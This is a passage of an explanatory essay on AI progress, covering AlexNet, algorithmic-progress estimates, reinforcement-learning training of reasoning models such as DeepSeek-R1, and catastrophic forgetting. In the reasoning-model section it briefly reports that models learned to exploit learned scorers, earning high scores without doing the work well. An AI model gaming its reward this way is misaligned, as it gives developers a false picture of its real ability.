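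- **Dropout.** During training, the program switched off each unit in two of the layers with probability one half, choosing afresh for every image, so that no unit could rely on particular others. Without this, the network fitted its training images too closely and did worse on new ones.
- **Training on graphics processing units (GPUs).** These chips, made for video games, perform many calculations at once. The network was too big for the memory of one card, so the team split it across two and trained it for five to six days.

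Even these were not all new. Researchers were using rectified units by 2010, and Dan Cireşan and colleagues had trained convolutional networks on GPUs in 2011. The Toronto group itself had introduced dropout a few months before the contest.

| Ingredient | Available from | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970s, widely known from 1986 | Several independent groups |
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 | Neural-network research |
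| Rectified units | 2010 at the latest | Neural-network research |
| Dropout | 2012 | The Toronto group |
| ImageNet | 2009 | People paid online to label photographs |
| Fast, cheap GPUs | About 2010 | The video-game market |

Krizhevsky and colleagues also measured the effects of some of their smaller design choices. Scaling each unit's output by its neighbours' activity reduced the error rate by 1.2 points, and changing how the network summarised neighbouring outputs reduced it by 0.3. Doubling the size of most of the convolutional layers, with the help of the second GPU, reduced it by another 1.2. Each of these is a small part of the network's lead of almost nine points. There is no similar figure for rectified units, because the team could not have experimented with such large networks without them.

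In a prologue and epilogue to a 2017 reprint, the three authors gave most of the credit to others. They wrote that deep networks had disappointed in the 1980s because they needed far more labelled data and computing power. They praised the people who had spent years developing convolutional networks, but called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". It held 15 million labelled images, while most earlier collections held tens of thousands. This is the winners' account, and it plays down the skill needed to make the networks, data and computing power work together. But the dates support it, since by 2012 the basic learning method had been available for 26 years and ImageNet for three.

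### How quickly the field changed

By the same account, computer vision changed direction within a year or two. Before 2012, most researchers in the field believed that people had to design a vision system by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. By 2015, deeper networks and better hardware had cut error rates by a further factor of three, bringing them close to human performance on still images.

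The change had started slightly earlier in speech recognition. By 2012, groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had improved their recognisers by replacing one component with a deep network. Neural translation systems became competitive in 2014, and Google switched its public translation service to neural networks in 2016. These translation systems used the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997 that reads a sentence one word at a time.

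Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, also for translation. They removed the word-by-word processing and relied on attention, a mechanism from 2014 that lets a network draw directly on any part of its input. A Transformer can therefore process all the words of a training text at once, which suits GPUs. OpenAI and Google released pretrained Transformers in 2018, and OpenAI released GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, in 2020. Vision, speech and language had each used their own methods, but within eight years of AlexNet all three relied on deep networks trained by backpropagation.

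### Two meanings of "as large as deep learning"

Deep learning had revolutionary effects, but the 2012 breakthrough introduced few new concepts. The AlexNet team added perhaps one new technique and a great deal of good engineering to ideas that any specialist knew. A forecast that continual learning needs a breakthrough "as large as deep learning" could therefore mean either that the field lacks a principle nobody has thought of yet, or that a known idea will transform the field once something else, such as data or computing power, lets it work.

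If the principle is unknown, nobody can list what is missing, and the date of its discovery is close to unpredictable. But the principle may already be known, perhaps from a paper decades old, and then forecasters should look at what it still needs in order to work. Its past failures could badly mislead them. In 2008, someone judging deep learning by its results would have seen two decades of disappointment, even though the data and hardware it needed were only a few years away.

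The specialists of the time misjudged what was missing too. Many vision researchers thought they needed better hand-designed features, and many neural-network researchers thought they needed a better way to start training. So disagreement among today's experts about what continual learning lacks is, by itself, weak evidence either for or against the need for a new principle. People remember backpropagation because it eventually worked, but most old ideas that failed in the 1980s would still fail with a million times the computing power.

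### Where measured progress came from

One successful case can't settle which kind of advance is more common. Language models offer a broader test because researchers can measure how much each change contributed. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method matches an old one's performance with a tenth of the computation, its gain is tenfold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that such gains multiplied to about 20,000-fold in roughly a decade.

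*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions produced this total. Its experiments trained small models with one component changed at a time, such as the type of unit or the training schedule. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

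The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes to see whether the gap between them grew. They fitted each family's prediction error with the formula

*L* = 1.9 + *A* · *C*<sup>−α</sup>

where *L* is the error, 1.9 is the part that no model can remove, *C* is the computation used in training and *A* is a constant. The exponent α sets how fast the error falls as computation grows, and it came out at 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to *C*<sup>0.39</sup>, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies it by about 2.4. When they removed the main improvements made to the Transformer since 2017, the exponent hardly changed.

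Extended to about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the amount of computation that the trend among notable models gives for 2023, these curves imply a total gain of 3,360-fold, which breaks down as follows:

| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6-fold |

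Because the three gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. On that scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total. They suggest that future progress may also depend more on fundamentally new designs than on refinements.

This seems to favour the search for a new principle, but the Transformer was itself largely a recombination of existing ideas. Attention was three years old in 2017, and backpropagation was much older. By the same curves, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already about 77-fold at 2017 levels of computation, and later growth in computing power added to it. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger Transformers of one modern design would appear to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when measured against the LSTM, but nothing when measured against a plain Transformer. A trend that looks like a steady stream of inventions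 could therefore come from using one invention at larger and larger scale.

The exact figures are uncertain because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the 2023 estimate extends the curves across several orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even with the more cautious of two methods of calculation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article by one of its researchers, calls the extrapolation heroic but accepts that dependence on scale is an important part of the explanation. Ho and colleagues, who compared published models statistically instead of running experiments, estimated that the Transformer contributed only a sevenfold gain, about a fifth of all gains on the logarithmic scale.

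Much of the rest may have come from data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained models from combinations of published designs and text collections released from 2019 to 2025. They report a 12-fold gain from better text and a 3.7-fold gain from better designs. Their models were small too, and the test questions were fairly easy. They also warn against dismissing the design work, because it mainly kept very large training runs from breaking down. Beren Millidge had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress, though he saw signs that true algorithmic advances had begun to matter more.

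Together with the history of AlexNet, these results make the second meaning more plausible than it first sounds. Large advances in deep learning have been rare, but they have mostly combined known parts and needed data or computing power to show their value. But all these studies measure how efficiently a model learns before release. A method that let a model keep learning afterwards might not show up as an efficiency gain, so it could still be an exception to this pattern.

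Gundlach and colleagues also point out that an advance of this kind is hard to recognise early, because its gains are modest in small models. Some methods might even do worse than existing ones in small models and overtake them only in larger ones. Most published experiments on continual learning use small models, so to find out whether a method matters, a laboratory has to test it at several sizes and see whether the benefit grows.

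## The second yardstick: how reasoning models were trained

Reasoning models arrived faster than deep learning did, and they replaced much less of existing practice. Their developers kept the Transformer and pretraining and added a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, in September 2024. By the following spring, several open research projects had trained their own.

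### How the training works

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Mirtaheri and colleagues applied to their small agent. It repeats one cycle:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. It chooses each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks every attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against test cases. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
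3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts become less likely.
5. The updated model makes new attempts at other problems.

The version of step 3 that became standard in open research comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For a group of *G* attempts with rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of attempt *i* is

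*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>G</sub>)) / std(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>G</sub>)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary.

Suppose a model makes four attempts and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training therefore raises the probability of the correct attempt with three times the weight it uses to lower the probability of each wrong one. If three of the four attempts were correct, each of those would have an advantage of only 0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the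 problem.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training also makes a pointless detour in a correct solution more likely. Useful steps occur more often in successful attempts, but this difference only becomes clear over very many attempts. DeepSeek's best-known training run took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The method also has two terms that keep the updates small. One limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and the other penalises the model for diverging from an earlier copy of itself.

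Most of this was already common practice. Developers had been using a 2017 algorithm, proximal policy optimization, to train chatbots on human preferences. It needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the expected reward. DeepSeek's version uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

### From a prompt to a training method

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues showed that large language models solve more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt includes worked examples with intermediate steps. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, doesn't change the model's weights. In the same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues turned it into a training method called STaR, for "self-taught reasoner". A model writes out its reasoning, a program keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and developers fine-tune the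 model on those. STaR already contained the central idea behind reasoning models, that a model can learn to reason from its own checked attempts.

*DeepSeekMath* gives some idea of what later methods added. In an experiment on a model with 1.3 billion weights, training on fresh attempts from the current model worked much better than training on attempts collected once at the start, and the difference appeared late in training. The group-relative method, which also learns from the wrong attempts that the simpler methods throw away, did better still.

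In 2023, researchers turned to checking individual steps. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label each step of many solutions as right or wrong, so that a model trained on the labels could score partial work. This seemed a natural way to give more precise feedback, and in the small *DeepSeekMath* experiment it also beat scoring only the answer. But when DeepSeek tried it in a large training run, the gains did not justify the extra computation. It was hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the scorer. DeepSeek also tried the kind of tree search that had worked for the board game Go, but abandoned it because text has far more possible continuations than a board game. Step-by-step scoring turned out to be unnecessary, as did the layer-by-layer training used before AlexNet.

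On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1-preview and a stronger model, o1. It reported that accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. It gave no training recipe, and OpenAI hid the models' raw reasoning from users, but specialists still recognised the general approach. That day, van Doorn (2024) started a thread, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, on a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean. Within minutes, Jason Rute replied that the approach strongly reminded him of what already worked in formal theorem proving.

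DeepSeek published a recipe for training a reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). The clearest test was R1-Zero, which the company trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it examples of human reasoning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%.

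| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% (of 64) |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% (of 64) |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% (of 64) |
| R1-Zero before training | 15.6% | – |
| R1-Zero after training | 77.9% | 86.7% (of 16) |

R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, and it began to re-examine its work and try other approaches without being programmed to. Its reasoning was also hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of readable examples at the start, a round of fine-tuning, and more reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the size of the fine-tuning set as about 800,000 samples. R1 scored 92.3 on a test of how much users would like its answers, compared with 53.6 for R1-Zero. Its AIME accuracy was 79.8%,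 hardly higher than R1-Zero's, so the simple method accounts for nearly all of the gain in mathematics.

DeepSeek published its recipe only four months after o1-preview was released. Moonshot AI described its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, the same month. By April 2025, open projects such as SimpleRLZoo, Oat-Zero and DAPO had applied the method to smaller models from other companies. Most of the resulting models were far weaker than R1, so these projects reproduced the method more than the result. But they show that the method did not depend on one laboratory's private data or unusual skill.

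### What made the problem tractable

*DeepSeek-R1* credits the result to the potential of the pretrained model, together with hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. The pretrained model's potential matters because the method can improve a weak ability much more easily than it can create one from nothing. If a model solves a problem in 15.6% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one success about 93% of the time. If it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, about 98% of groups will contain no success, and the model will learn nothing from them.

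DeepSeek's pretrained model had 671 billion weights and had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have picked up some of its reasoning from them indirectly. A year earlier, DeepSeek had used the same basic algorithm on a model with 7 billion weights, and accuracy on a set of competition problems rose only from 46.8% to 51.7%. The later run, on the larger model, also allowed attempts of at least 32,768 tokens instead of 1,024 and replaced a learned scorer with fixed rules. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much the better starting model contributed, but the algorithm alone was not enough to produce a large gain.

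The checks also had to be fast and hard to fool. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, names automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to these models, because it no longer had to depend on human preferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise ties the success of DeepSeek's algorithm to its focus on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek avoided learned scorers for reasoning tasks because models found ways to earn high scores without doing the work well. It did use them to make the finished model more helpful, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Software engineering tasks took so long to evaluate that DeepSeek did little large-scale training on them, and R1 was not much better at them than the company's previous model.

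The remaining conditions are easier to overlook. The reinforcement-learning algorithms already existed, and so did the software to run them on language models. Laboratories could also use established tests, such as the AIME, to track progress during a single training run. That made it easier to drop an approach that wasn't working, as DeepSeek did with step-by-step scoring and tree search.

### New abilities or existing ones

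Researchers still disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or helps it use existing ones more reliably. If it mainly does the latter, pretraining deserves much of the credit for the breakthrough.

The usual test is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on one attempt therefore has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256. *DeepSeekMath* had already found that reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer more accurate without improving pass@*k*, and took this as a sign that the model's fundamental abilities had not grown.

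Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this across several families of models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts at each problem in one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 problems it rarely got right, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that the trained models' abilities came from the original models and did not extend beyond them.

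Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, take the other side. They point out that small improvements multiply across steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem with probability 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or 0.24%. At 70% per step, the probability is 16.8%. They trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that needed two to five operations. The trained models solved some problems they had previously failed to solve, and their success rate on whole problems closely followed the product of their success rates on the separate steps.

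This disagreement is partly about how many failures show that a problem is beyond a model. Wang and colleagues set the number at 128 in a row. A model with a 0.24% chance of solving a five-step problem will usually fail that many times, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, a number that Yue and colleagues consider realistic. The two teams can therefore disagree about whether solving five-step problems is a new ability. The choice of cutoff matters less for longer problems. A model with a 30% chance of getting each step right would solve a twenty-step problem about once in 30 billion attempts. If it learned to do so regularly, it would have gained something new in any practical sense, even if it had learned no new kind of step.

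In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then added a teacher's worked solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the model's limit, followed by more reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the original model's. This shows that a model's range can grow, but the new material came from the teacher. They also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did extend a model's range.

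Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a model with 4 billion weights before and after training that raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the original's. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained one always did, was enough to recover 35%. The few substituted tokens had large effects because everything the original model wrote afterwards depended on them, and its solutions became nearly twice as long. The original model evidently already had most of the knowledge needed to write those solutions, and training improved its decisions at a small number of points.

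On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly made small and medium-sized models better at using what they already knew. These experiments do not show what much longer training does to a leading commercial model. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, an article from a European policy institute, called the o1 models a new paradigm because they could improve their answers by using more computation on each question. Khoja and Hiscott's smaller class, the standard breakthrough, fits better, since developers added a stage of training and kept almost everything else. But the step was small only because pretraining had already produced models that could sometimes reason correctly. Anyone who expects a step of the same size to deliver continual learning needs to show that today's models already have some of the ability it requires.

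## Training on new things without losing the old

The simplest way to give a deployed model lasting skills would be to keep training it the way it was first trained. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before as it learns something new. The problem has been known since at least 1989, when the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small networks. The loss is closer to amnesia than to ordinary human forgetting, according to *A neuro-inspired computational model of life-long learning and catastrophic interference*.

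### Why a network forgets

A model with only two weights is enough to show the effect. Its output is

*w*<sub>1</sub>·*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>·*x*<sub>2</sub>

In task A, the inputs (1, 1) should give 1. In task B, the inputs (1, 0) should give 0. Suppose the model has learned A with the weights (0.5, 0.5) and now trains on B alone. Its output for B is 0.5 instead of 0, so the training program lowers *w*<sub>1</sub> until the error disappears. It doesn't change *w*<sub>2</sub>, because the second input is zero and so *w*<sub>2</sub> contributed nothing to the error. The weights end at (0, 0.5), which gives the correct output for B but lowers A's output from 1 to 0.5.

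A single set of weights, (0, 1), solves both tasks, and alternating between training on A and B converges to it. Suppose each correction removes the whole error on the current example. From (0, 0.5), a correction on A moves the weights to (0.25, 0.75), and a correction on B then moves them to (0, 0.75). Each further round halves the remaining distance to (0, 1).

How much the model forgets depends on how much the tasks overlap. A training step on B changes A's output in proportion to the sum of the products of their matching inputs, here 1·1 + 1·0 = 1. If B's inputs had been (1, −1), the sum would have been zero, and training on B would not have changed A's output. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* explains forgetting in larger networks the same way. These networks spread each thing they learn over many units, so different things share units and interfere with one another. Using a larger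 network, sparser activity or interleaved training reduces the overlap.

### Replaying old examples

Interleaved training needs the old examples, which a system that learns from a stream of experience has only if it stored them. Training again on stored examples is called replay. In 1995, James McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain solves the problem with two learning systems. As Transformer describes it, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes slowly, much as an artificial network does. The neocortex can then learn a new memory gradually, mixed with other experiences. The deep Q network, which learned Atari games, used a simple form of replay in which it stored recent play and trained on a mixture of moments from it.

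Replay requires storing more data with each new task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called it impractical for large numbers of tasks for this reason. One way around this is to have a language model write its own practice examples of what it already knows. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites work by Huang and colleagues in which this reduced forgetting. Developers can also mix a sample of their old training data with the new.

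Choosing a small sample is difficult because rare events can still matter. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the strategy game StarCraft II. A player can sometimes win in the opening minutes by rushing small units into an undefended base. Good players build walls to prevent this, so the attack rarely happens in their games. A small sample of typical games might therefore leave it out, even though the possibility of the attack influences how everyone plays.

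### Protecting the weights that matter

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, at DeepMind, tried to do without the old examples. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters to task A and then resists changes to the important ones while the network learns task B. It minimises

*L*(θ) = *L*<sub>B</sub>(θ) + Σ<sub>i</sub> (λ/2) · *F*<sub>i</sub> · (θ<sub>i</sub> − θ\*<sub>A,i</sub>)²

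where *L*<sub>B</sub> is the error on task B, θ<sub>i</sub> is a weight, θ\*<sub>A,i</sub> is its value after task A, and λ sets the strength of the protection. *F*<sub>i</sub>, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the error on A would rise if that weight moved. Each weight is in effect on a spring that pulls it back to its old value, and the important weights have stiffer springs.

In the two-weight example, both weights matter equally to A, so *F* is 1 for each. If the error on B is half the square of the difference between output and target, and λ is 1, the method minimises

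½*w*<sub>1</sub>² + ½(*w*<sub>1</sub> − 0.5)² + ½(*w*<sub>2</sub> − 0.5)²

The minimum is at (0.25, 0.5). A's output is then 0.75 instead of 1, and B's is 0.25 instead of 0, so the model solves neither task. Changing λ only moves error from one task to the other, and the two errors always add up to 0.5.

The method fails here because it treats each weight separately. Task A only needs the two weights to add up to 1, so lowering *w*<sub>1</sub> does no harm if *w*<sub>2</sub> rises by the same amount. A penalty on changes to the sum, ½(*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> − 1)², would lead straight to (0, 1). But recording how every pair of weights interacts requires a table whose size is the square of the number of weights, or 10<sup>18</sup> entries for a model with a billion weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues ignored the interactions to keep the computation manageable, and called their rough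 estimate of each weight's importance a significant weakness.

Real networks, unlike the example, have so many weights that a good solution to B probably exists close to the one for A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits, creating each new task by scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way. Ordinary training soon damaged performance on earlier tasks. A penalty that protected all weights equally preserved that performance better but kept the network from learning new tasks properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned the new tasks and remembered the old ones, and its errors rose only modestly over a long series of tasks. Earlier methods had handled at most two scramblings.

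The researchers also trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, giving it up to 1 point per game, with 1 meaning human-level play. With ordinary training, its total never reached 1. With consolidation, the network learned several games, though it did worse than ten separate networks would have. It also had help from a component that recognised which game it was playing, a few weights reserved for each game, and a separate replay store for each. When the researchers altered weights that the method had rated irrelevant, play got worse, so the method was underestimating how much those weights mattered.

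Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* in a paper of the same name, and confirmed on digit images that consolidation greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that such results carry over to other kinds of problem, because most of the field tests its methods by adding new categories to an image classifier. For example, if a robot arm has to keep its hand on the surface of an imaginary sphere to avoid collisions, a penalty that keeps the weights close to their old values does not guarantee that the hand stays there. They also point out that some forgetting is useful, since a robot that has learned to push one kind of box badly should replace the habit.

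### When a network stops learning

A network that remembers everything can still fail at continual learning if it loses the ability to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave the most thorough demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They divided the 1,000 categories of ImageNet into pairs, such as cats and houses, and trained a network to tell apart one pair after another. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 small images and was then tested on 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, so any decline in test accuracy would come from the network itself.

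In the 2023 preprint of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about the accuracy of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Accuracy dropped severely with many network designs and training settings.

In another experiment, a network learned 100 categories of image, five at a time. It kept training on all the old categories, so forgetting could not explain any loss of accuracy. Up to 40 categories, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, so earlier learning was helping. After that the advantage disappeared, and by the hundredth category its accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's.

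The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, using proximal policy optimization, the algorithm developers had used to train chatbots. The robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed. Such experiments usually stop at about 3 million steps, which may be why the collapse had attracted little attention. Forgetting also contributed to the collapse, since the robot lost a good way of walking it had already found.

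Part of the cause lies in rectified units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If changes to the weights make a unit's input negative for every example, the weights that feed it receive no corrections, and the unit stops learning. In one series of 800 tasks, this happened to up to a quarter of the units. The remaining weights also grew larger, which slows learning, and the units became more alike. Some standard tools made the problem worse, including dropout, one of the techniques behind AlexNet.

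Continual backpropagation, the remedy proposed by Dohare and colleagues, keeps replacing the least useful units. After each training step it updates a score for every hidden unit:

*u*<sub>i</sub> ← 0.99 · *u*<sub>i</sub> + 0.01 · |*h*<sub>i</sub>| · Σ<sub>k</sub> |*w*<sub>ik</sub>|

where *h*<sub>i</sub> is the unit's output and the *w*<sub>ik</sub> are the weights that carry it to the next layer. A unit scores low if it is usually silent or if the next layer hardly uses it. From time to time the program takes the lowest-scoring unit, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the change does not disturb what the network already does. It then leaves the new unit alone for a while to give it time to become useful. In the 100-category experiment, it replaced about one unit in the final hidden layer every 200 updates.

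This small change removed the loss of plasticity in that experiment. In the ImageNet series, the network was still learning well on the 5,000th pair. It reached its best accuracy there after about 10 passes through the images, compared with about 125 for a fresh network. Simpler remedies also worked in some tests. For example, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero kept the ImageNet network learning for at least 5,000 tasks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that language model developers often use a version of this penalty already.

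The same article reports a suspicion that loss of plasticity is partly an artefact of abrupt switches between artificial tasks. Dohare and colleagues also found the loss in a problem that changed slowly, which is some evidence against this, though the network there had only five hidden units. Nobody knows how serious the effect would be in a leading language model. In Dohare and colleagues' tests, wider networks lost less plasticity, and they expect little trouble when a model goes through only a few rounds of fine-tuning. They did not study large language models because the many training runs needed would have cost too much.

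### The claim that forgetting is curable

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, founded Oak Lab in 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. In an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. In his approach, the system learns a separate step size for each weight as it goes, so most weights barely change when a new example arrives. It also keeps generating random new units and testing whether they are useful, as continual backpropagation does. Sutton and Javed hope to get the two methods working together within the next couple of years.

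Javed added that developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else. The two-weight example suggests why. A model that starts task B at (0.5, 0.5) will damage A whatever its step sizes are, because B's example produces no correction for *w*<sub>2</sub>. But if the model had learned A using *w*<sub>2</sub> alone, it would start B at (0, 1), and learning B would not damage A.

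The published evidence supports only part of Sutton's claim. Continual backpropagation addresses loss of plasticity, but according to the *Nature* paper, its current form does not tackle forgetting. Preventing forgetting would therefore depend mainly on the learned step sizes, and neither founder cited a result for those in a large model. Javed said that many researchers explored similar ideas from 2016 to 2018, in more limited settings. He also expects performance to get worse before it gets better, which he thinks will deter the big laboratories. He may be right, but this expectation also means that poor early results would not count against the plan. The founders also have a financial reason to be optimistic, since Sutton mentioned that he had talked to his hosts about investing.

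Leiphone's *强化学习大本营新作* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, describes FAME, another method from the University of Alberta, where Sutton teaches. FAME returns to the idea of two memory systems, pairing a fast learner modelled on the hippocampus with a slower one modelled on the cortex. When a new task arrives, a statistical test determines whether the fast learner starts from the slow learner's knowledge, from the previous task or from random weights. The slow learner then incorporates what the fast learner has learned while minimising an explicit measure of forgetting. FAME did better than several established methods on Atari games and simulated robot tasks, and its lead grew with the number of tasks. These problems are still far smaller than those a language model has to handle.

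If Sutton and Javed are right, developers would have to replace their largest models but could keep layered networks and backpropagation. That change could be a paradigm shift on Khoja and Hiscott's scale, though a smaller one than deep learning was.

### Whether larger models forget less

A special algorithm may be less necessary if larger models forget less. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers went wrong by studying many tasks in small networks. In wider networks, the corrections for different tasks overlap less, as in the example with inputs (1, −1). Pretrained models also forget less than models that start from random weights, and this advantage grows with model size. A little-known 1993 paper had already reported that earlier training on related tasks reduces interference.

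The article also points out that language models are trained in several stages on very different material, which would not work if each stage destroyed what the model had learned in earlier ones. This is a good argument against the idea that forgetting is unavoidable. But there are only a few stages, and engineers choose the data, smooth the transitions and test the results. A model that learned from its own work every day would have much less supervision.

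Direct measurements conflict on whether larger models forget less. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that they consistently do. A version of the language model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights lost much less of its ability in other languages than one with half a billion, though forgetting grew worse with more fine-tuning data. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* cites the opposite result from Luo and colleagues, who found that forgetting increased with model size, with a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

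Part of the conflict may come from how far a model's score can fall. Random guessing earns about 25% on MMLU, which offers four answers to each question. A small model that scores 30% can lose only about five points before it is guessing, while a large one that scores 70% can lose about 45. The training settings matter too. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) note in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that Luo and colleagues used a fixed training recipe, and show in their own experiments how misleading a fixed recipe can be.

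Researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on examples of how to use software tools, then tested older abilities such as coding and general knowledge. With smaller training steps and batches, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use than with larger ones, but 9.27 points higher on the older abilities. Someone who looked only at the tool-use scores would have chosen the more damaging settings. In another test, the model learned to answer chemistry questions and then to use tools. Gentler settings in the second stage let it learn tool use without losing its chemistry, while harsher ones caused catastrophic forgetting.

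Some researchers had blamed forgetting on training with examples the model didn't produce, and had proposed self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers. Joshi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning could compete with self-distillation when they chose its settings both for learning new material and for keeping old abilities. Self-distillation was less sensitive to the settings, but it also caused severe forgetting under some of them.

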